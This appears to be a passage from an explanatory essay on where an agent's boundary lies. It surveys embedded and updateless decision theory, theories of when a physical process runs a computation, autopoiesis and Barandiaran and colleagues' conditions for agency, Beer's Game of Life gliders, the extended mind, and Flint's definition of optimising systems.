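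A causal decision theorist would object that cooperating can't change what the twin does in the same round, and that defecting gives a payoff 1 higher whatever the twin does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory treats an action as an intervention from outside the world. If deciding is part of the world, they say, an agent that ignores what its decision reveals discards evidence. By the same reasoning, an embedded agent facing Newcomb's problem should take only the opaque box if doing so raises the probability that it contains $1,000,000 by more than 0.1 percentage points, since the other box contains $1,000.

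An agent that treats its actions as evidence can also get stuck in its usual behaviour. If it believes that any departure from that behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, it never departs from it and so never tests the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs of this kind makes that policy look best. The belief that supports cooperation between twins, "if I defected, so would my twin", also goes untested while both keep cooperating.

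Part of the boundary remains here too. A history still consists of actions and percepts that the modeller lists in advance, and the actual universe combines a policy with an environment. Meulemans and colleagues concede that a Cartesian agent would behave exactly like the embedded agent if it were certain of one suitably constructed environment, in which percepts depend on the agent's actions in exactly the way the embedded agent expects. They think this equivalence hides an important difference, because the embedded agent is uncertain which universe it is in and could use that uncertainty to explore.

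### The agent as a computation

On a more radical view, an agent is a computation and exists wherever that computation runs. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 thermostats with the same program, and the grid will fail if they all turn on their heaters at six o'clock on a cold evening. If each thermostat is a separate agent and the others are part of its environment, its own heater makes almost no difference to the grid. But if the agent is the program, its decision determines what all 10,000 heaters do, so it has good reason to stagger them. A boundary around a single thermostat would then enclose only one of the places where the agent runs.

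Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, which he set out in a 2009 forum post, takes this view. Dai supposes that the agent is a program S and that it has preferences about how various other programs run, with the world among them. In Newcomb's problem, the world program uses S twice:

- The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if S outputs "one", and nothing otherwise.
- The payoff is the contents of the opaque box, plus $1,000 if S outputs "both".

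The agent compares what would follow if S output "one" with what would follow if S output "both". Since S is the same program in both lines, the results are $1,000,000 and $1,000, so the agent takes one box. It doesn't need to know whether it is running in the chooser's head or in the predictor's computer.

The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't use what it sees to narrow down the possible worlds before choosing. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the large one only if it expects you to leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. An agent that sees the million and updates on it has no further reason to leave the extra $1,000, whether it reasons causally or evidentially. A predictor that knows this leaves the large box empty. Dai's agent instead evaluates the rule "on seeing the large box full, take only that one" as if it hadn't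 yet looked. It therefore follows the rule, and the predictor fills the large box.

It is unclear how to work out "what would follow if S output 'both'". S is a definite program, so if it outputs "one", the supposition that it outputs "both" is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. Emmy had a similar problem with the five-dollar bill. Dai left this step to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". Meulemans and colleagues raise the same objection to functional decision theory, a close relative, and they present their own approach as a way to get similar results from ordinary Bayesian uncertainty.

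Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) is a more mathematical attempt. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions rather than just one, and picks the policy with the best guaranteed result across the set. This lets it reason about worlds too complicated to describe exactly, including worlds that respond to its policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent of this kind for simple problems such as Newcomb's.

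The physicalist part of Kosoy's theory concerns where the agent is. Each hypothesis links the physical state of the world to the outputs of programs, which the agent may be unable to work out. A mathematical construction uses this link to derive which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from that program would have required a different physical state. The agent's goals concern which programs run and what they output, so the theory doesn't have to begin with a list of sensors. One drawback is that the agent can't prefer a world merely because it runs fewer computations. Someone who wishes a miserable simulation had never run can't express that preference in the theory.

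### When does a physical process run a computation?

If an agent is wherever its computation runs, we need to know when a physical process runs a given computation, and no account of this is generally accepted. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the idea of a physical process running a computation is empty without further restrictions. A rock's physical state is always changing slightly. Suppose a thermostat's states over four minutes are "off, on, on, off". If we label the rock's states over those minutes the same way, the rock seems to have run the thermostat's program. With other labels, it would seem to have run any other program that takes the same number of steps.

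David Chalmers replied that running a program requires more than matching a single sequence of states. The thermostat would have stayed off at the second minute if the room had been warm, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. A physical system must also have separate parts that match the separate parts of the program's state. These conditions exclude Putnam's rock but leave open which physical parts and level of detail to use.

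Scott Aaronson has suggested looking at how much of the computation the labelling does. One could in principle interpret the motion of a waterfall as a game of chess, but finding the move from the waterfall would take as much computing as finding it without one, so the interpreter is playing chess, not the waterfall. This gives a principled reason to reject strange labellings. The test is a matter of degree, since a labelling can do only part of the computation.

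Kosoy's construction is itself a reply, because it gives a definite mathematical criterion that requires the dependence on a program's output to hold across possibilities, not just in what actually happens. But the result of applying the criterion depends on the agent's hypotheses about physics, so two agents with different hypotheses could disagree about where a program is running.

Near-copies raise a further problem. A thermostat that heats below 70°F and one that heats below 69°F behave differently only at temperatures between the two. If only exact copies count as the same agent, these thermostats are different agents. If near-copies also count, someone has to decide how similar they must be. Meulemans and colleagues can treat similarity as a matter of degree. The average similarity is the mutual information between policy and environment under the agent's initial beliefs, and if that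 is zero, the agent behaves like an ordinary Cartesian one.

Some predictors don't run the agent's computation. Suppose Newcomb's predictor relies on a questionnaire that people filled in years ago, and is right 99% of the time. Dai's world program would then contain S only once, at the moment of choice, and an agent that looks only for copies of itself would take both boxes. An evidential agent would take one box because of the statistical link between its choice and the prediction. But it would also take one box if a gene caused both the questionnaire answers and the tendency to take one box, even though many people who favour one box in the original problem would take both in that case.

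## Is the agent a self-maintaining organisation, or the whole loop?

A program remains the same program when someone copies it to another machine, so if the agent is a computation, its body hardly matters. In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela started instead from how a living body keeps producing itself.

They called this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components, and those components keep the network running. The standard example is a living cell. Reactions inside the cell build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules together. If the membrane bursts, the reactions soon stop and nothing is left to rebuild it. A thermostat isn't autopoietic, because a factory made its sensor and switch, and neither helps produce the other.

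*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) explains Maturana and Varela's distinction between a thing's *organisation*, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, and its *structure*, its actual parts at a given moment. A change is destructive if it ends the organisation. Being crushed by an anvil would be destructive, while eating a psychedelic mushroom would alter a person's structure and leave the organisation intact. The theory can therefore describe both an agent's destruction and its alteration, which a Cartesian model leaves out.

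The membrane is not quite the boundary of the network. As McGann, in *Facing life*, points out, a cell is closed in its organisation but has to stay open in its structure, because it would run down without food from outside. Some of the processes that define the cell cross its wall. A human body also contains several such networks, and Varela counted the nervous system and the immune system among them. McGann concludes that no single description of an agent is the correct one. (Friston's Markov blankets are an attempt to put self-maintenance of this kind into mathematics.)

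### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, build a definition of agency on this tradition. Abel and colleagues adapted their conditions to argue that agency depends on the observer, but Barandiaran and colleagues think that a real agent meets them without an observer's help:

- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
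- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity by norms that come from its own organisation.

The argument for individuality relies on a regress. If an observer has to draw the agent's boundary, something must make the observer an individual too. A second observer could do that, but would then need a third. This shows at most that some individuals must define themselves. An engineer who is such an individual could still draw a robot's boundary without starting a regress.

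Asymmetry is harder to define. Requiring the agent to supply the energy would rule out gliding, which is something a bird does even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Looking for statistical influence from the agent to the world would not distinguish a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, since both move in almost the same way once they are in the air, even though only the diver is acting.

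Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, *modulation*:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), over some period T

S and E are the states of the agent and the environment. Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other, and p is a part of Q that the agent can change. Only the last of the three equations treats the agent and the environment differently. At the edge of the cliff, the diver's muscles change p by ending contact with the ground, and gravity causes nearly all the motion after that. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a parameter or a variable, so this condition still depends on the observer.

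Their examples show what each condition rules out.

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis that benefits it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent. The person's tremor comes from their own body but serves none of their norms, and the warmth serves the kitten's norm but comes from its mother.

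A protocell, a minimal cell that researchers can simulate or partly build, shows how the three conditions could arise together. Its reactions produce one another and a membrane, which makes it an individual. It falls apart unless those reactions run in certain ways, so some circumstances are good or bad for the protocell itself. Because it is fragile and needs supplies, it must eventually act to change those circumstances. In one of the simplest cases, it pumps ions against their natural flow to regulate the concentrations inside.

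The full definition has two parts:

1. The system is a network of processes. Each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any of them would tend to run down in isolation. The network also depends on conditions in its environment.
2. The system changes the constraints on its exchanges with the environment in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes.

The self-sustaining network could consist of habits or patterns of brain activity rather than metabolic processes, so a robot could in principle qualify as an agent. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because its parts don't sustain one another and its norm of 70°F comes from its owner. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that researchers shouldn't treat a system that only optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. That excludes the standard reinforcement learning agent, because Sutton and Barto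 deliberately place the reward outside the agent.

The definition accounts for where goals come from, which most of the information measures did not. But it gives awkward results in edge cases. It counts an outside process as part of the environment only if the process affects the system *and* the system affects it, which, taken literally, excludes the sun from a plant's environment. A bee that dies defending its hive maintains none of its own processes, so the agent in that case would have to be the colony.

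### Two systems in one loop

Randall Beer gives less weight to the agent's upkeep and more to its traffic with the world. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. In general form:

da/dt = F(a; S(e))

de/dt = G(e; M(a))

Here a is the agent's state and e is the environment's. S(e) is the environment's effect on the agent through its senses, and M(a) is the agent's effect on the environment through its movements. Each effect is a parameter in the equation of the system it acts on, so the rule for how each system changes varies as the other's state changes.

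A heater with a gradual control shows why this matters. Let r be the room's temperature above its target and h the heater's output above the level that would hold the target, in suitable units, with time in hours:

dr/dt = −r + 2h

dh/dt = −h − 2r

If we hold h at zero, the room drifts smoothly to its target and stops there, and the heater does the same if we hold r at zero. When the two are coupled, a room that starts 10 degrees too cold reaches the target after about 47 minutes and then overshoots it by 2.3 degrees. The overshoot is a property of the pair, so we would not find it by studying either part alone.

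*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) applies this approach to a simulated agent that slides left and right while an object falls towards it. Seven distance sensors feed a network of 14 model neurons, which a genetic algorithm tuned to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The best agent scored 97.08% on 10,000 random trials. It centres itself under the object, then scans from side to side. If the object is a circle, the scans shrink until the agent is directly below it, and if it is a diamond, the agent makes a large move away. The agent catches a diamond by mistake if it starts exactly overhead, because body, network and surroundings are all symmetrical and nothing makes the agent move to either side.

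Beer argues that we can't attribute such behaviour to the brain, the body or the environment alone. The model's equations fit this view. Fourteen of its 16 variables describe neurons, and the other two give the object's position relative to the agent, which belongs to neither the agent nor the environment. But coupling doesn't remove the boundary, because the modeller has to sort the variables into a and e before writing the equations, and S and M are an interface in continuous form.

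### A boundary remade at every step

In Beer's work on the Game of Life, the agent's boundary comes from the pattern's self-maintenance. He first proposed treating a glider as a self-producing system in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). Beer defines a glider as 22 cells, made up of the five live cells that most people identify it with and the 17 dead cells that touch them. The dead cells form its boundary. He includes them because the live cells produce the glider's next stage only if all the other cells touching them are dead.

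The grid's rules remake the glider's boundary at every step. After 16 steps, the glider contains none of its original 22 cells, and only a set of relations lasts. Because Beer's account identifies the glider by those relations, it can track the glider beyond any fixed block of cells.

Another 24 cells surround the boundary, and they can form 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, patterns. Beer tested every pattern on the two shapes that a glider alternates between, the "wedge" and the "rocket". Within one step, 99.57% of the patterns destroyed the wedge and 99.87% destroyed the rocket. Each remaining pattern had one of a few other effects.

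| Shape | Effect | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | None | 8,320 |
| Wedge | Skips a step of its cycle, same direction | 21,112 |
| Wedge | Reverses direction (two versions) | 8,192 and 34,816 |
| Rocket | None | 15,456 |
| Rocket | Turns by 90 degrees | 7,040 |

Apart from dying, a glider can respond in only six ways to the 16.8 million patterns that a modeller could treat as possible observations. These responses sort the patterns it survives into six classes, which follow from what the glider needs in order to continue. A pattern's effect also depends on the glider's current form, since any pattern that makes a wedge skip a step kills a rocket. The cells that serve as sensors vary as well. In the smaller of the two reversing classes, 11 of the 24 surrounding cells can take any value, while for an undisturbed rocket only two can.

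These tests impose one pattern from outside. In a real grid, the surroundings obey the same rules as the glider and react to it, an interaction that Maturana and Varela call *structural coupling*. Beer therefore paired a wedge with each survivable pattern in an otherwise empty grid and let both develop. Of 72,440 wedges that survived the first step, 4,458 survived the second and 2,241 lasted beyond the tenth. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) works out every possible life of a glider in sufficiently small universes.

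It is doubtful that any of this makes a glider an agent. A 2×2 square of live cells also regenerates itself at every step, and it does nothing else. Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that autopoiesis only distinguishes life from death, and that an agent must also regulate itself with respect to the limits of its survival. Beer replies that the disturbances a glider survives already leave it in different states, which change how it will react to later disturbances, so adaptation may need no separate mechanism. That seems too generous, because a dent also changes how a tin can will react to the next blow, and we wouldn't say the can has adapted.

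### Otto's notebook

Self-production tends to put the boundary around a body, but coupling gives a reason to move it outwards. The best-known argument for doing so is Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address there and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They say a process outside the head should count as part of the mind if it would count when it took place inside.

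Clark and Chalmers don't extend the mind to everything a person uses. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds. A library book he opens once meets none of these conditions.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a mind isn't the same as being part of one. They give the example of a thermostat, in which a metal strip expands and contracts with the room's temperature, but the expansion doesn't spread into the room. Similarly, Otto's thinking may depend on his notebook without taking place there. They add that marks on paper have meaning only by convention, while thoughts have it in their own right. They also argue that human memory has features a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list.

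Clark replies that coupling was never supposed to make a notebook think. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it is still part of a system that does, because of the role it plays there. This answers the charge of confusing coupling with membership, but the two sides still disagree about which roles count. Otto's notebook qualifies as memory if memory is whatever stores facts and guides action, but not if memory is the particular mechanism that psychologists study in people. The experiments by Martin and colleagues with marked paths can't decide this, because both sides accept that external aids work.

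Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of tools open, but their definition suggests testing whether the notebook belongs to a network of processes that keep one another going. Otto keeps the notebook up to date, and the notebook helps him to live. But the paper would last for years in a drawer, whereas a process in the network should run down unless the others sustain it. Otto's *habit* of consulting the notebook would lapse without the notebook, so the habit is a better candidate for being part of the network than the paper is.

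### Optimisation without an optimiser

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimising system* without requiring an agent. It is a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of configurations, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that does the optimising, if there is one, and the thing that changes.

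One of Flint's examples is a computer that finds the square root of two. The program keeps an estimate x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

This program moves x downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero at √2. If the first estimate is 1, the next is 1.004, and later ones rise gradually towards 1.414. If someone then overwrites the estimate with 5, the next value is 4.54, and the estimates fall back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference, but this one ends with the same result.

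The basin is smaller than Flint claims, because it doesn't include every number that the computer can represent. Any starting value between 0 and about 15.8 leads to √2. From −1, however, the program goes to −1.004 and ends at the negative root. From 100 it jumps to about −3,899, and the estimates then swing further and further from zero. Flint says that a system dies when it leaves its basin, so the definition also covers a system destroyed by a falling anvil.

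A room with a thermostat is also an optimising system, because it returns to 70°F after someone lets in cold air. We can say this without deciding whether the sensor belongs to the agent. The boundary becomes a matter of degree, which Flint calls *duality*. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic, since it can cope if someone shifts the vase but not if someone cuts its wires. A tree regrows after someone lops a branch or even fells the trunk, but it is not highly dualistic, because no part of it does the optimising while another part undergoes it. A person and the surrounding economy may together tend towards a full bank account, and the person's liver is necessary for that, but Flint would say there need be no answer to whether the liver is an optimiser or which part is responsible.

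The definition also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint accepts this and ranks systems by robustness. With a robot to lift the ball over barriers, the system can recover from many more disturbances. Another measure, *retargetability*, distinguishes the system with the robot more sharply from the ball and valley alone. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it push the ball uphill, but no tiny change to the valley would do that. The later essay *Defining optimization* treats simple attractors as a difficult case for nearly every definition of this kind, on the grounds that people care about optimisation because it is in some way surprising.

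Flint's account also still depends on the modeller's choices. Flint says that a table of moving billiard balls is not an optimising system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. But if a configuration includes the balls' speeds, "every ball at rest", wherever the balls stop, is a tiny target set that the table reaches despite the nudge. The boundary between agent and environment matters less in this account, but Flint has to draw one around the whole system, such as a sealed cube of soil and air 100 metres across for the tree.

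### Agents that form along the way

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in *Open-ended Intelligence* (2015), object to starting with finished individuals of any kind. They draw on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who thought we should explain individuals by the process that forms them, which he called *individuation*. On their view, intelligence is mainly the process by which interacting elements come to coordinate, so that some of them form a unit with its own boundary and concerns, rather than a skill that an agent applies to a given goal. Such units can become elements of larger ones, and their boundaries are always provisional.

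Gliders in the Game of Life are a small example of individuals forming. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer starts from random grids that contain no gliders and explains how glider density changes over time by the rates at which gliders appear, persist and perish. Beer already knew which pattern to count, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas describe how units might form in general and give no comparable rule for telling when coordination has produced a new one, so their account is difficult to test.

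### What one can still calculate

These accounts can describe how an agent comes into being, how it dies, and why its sensitivity to the world changes with its own state, all of which an interface leaves unexplained. Barandiaran and colleagues can also explain why some outcomes matter to a bacterium without anyone assigning it a reward.

The drawback is that calculation quickly becomes difficult. For the fan heater, a few probabilities are enough to work out the best policy. For the glider, adding the next ring of 32 cells to the 24 that Beer tested gives 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) possible surroundings for each shape. Barandiaran and colleagues want a definition that can be applied to a simulation almost automatically, but they concede that theirs isn't yet formal enough. And if the agent is the whole loop, it is unclear what a best action would be, because no part of the system has a set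 of options.

A modeller who starts from a self-maintaining organisation can sometimes recover an interface between agent and environment afterwards. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, describe a glider as a network of 352 local processes joined by 5,912 dependencies. Using only this network, they reconstruct how the processes fit together in space, and then which disturbances change the glider from one of its 16 versions to another (two shapes, each in eight rotations and reflections). The result is a small state machine whose inputs are the six classes of disturbance the glider can survive. A modeller could add a state for a destroyed glider and use the machine in an ordinary agent-environment loop, where an anvil could then destroy the agent.

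Of these accounts, this one comes closest to deriving an agent's inputs from its own workings, but so far it works only on a grid. Beer and colleagues don't know what should replace the network of separate processes in a continuous world. Even on the grid, the boundary between life and death depends partly on their choice to count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation for a single step. If they counted a glider that immediately reassembled itself as the same glider, it would survive more disturbances, and the state machine would need more inputs.
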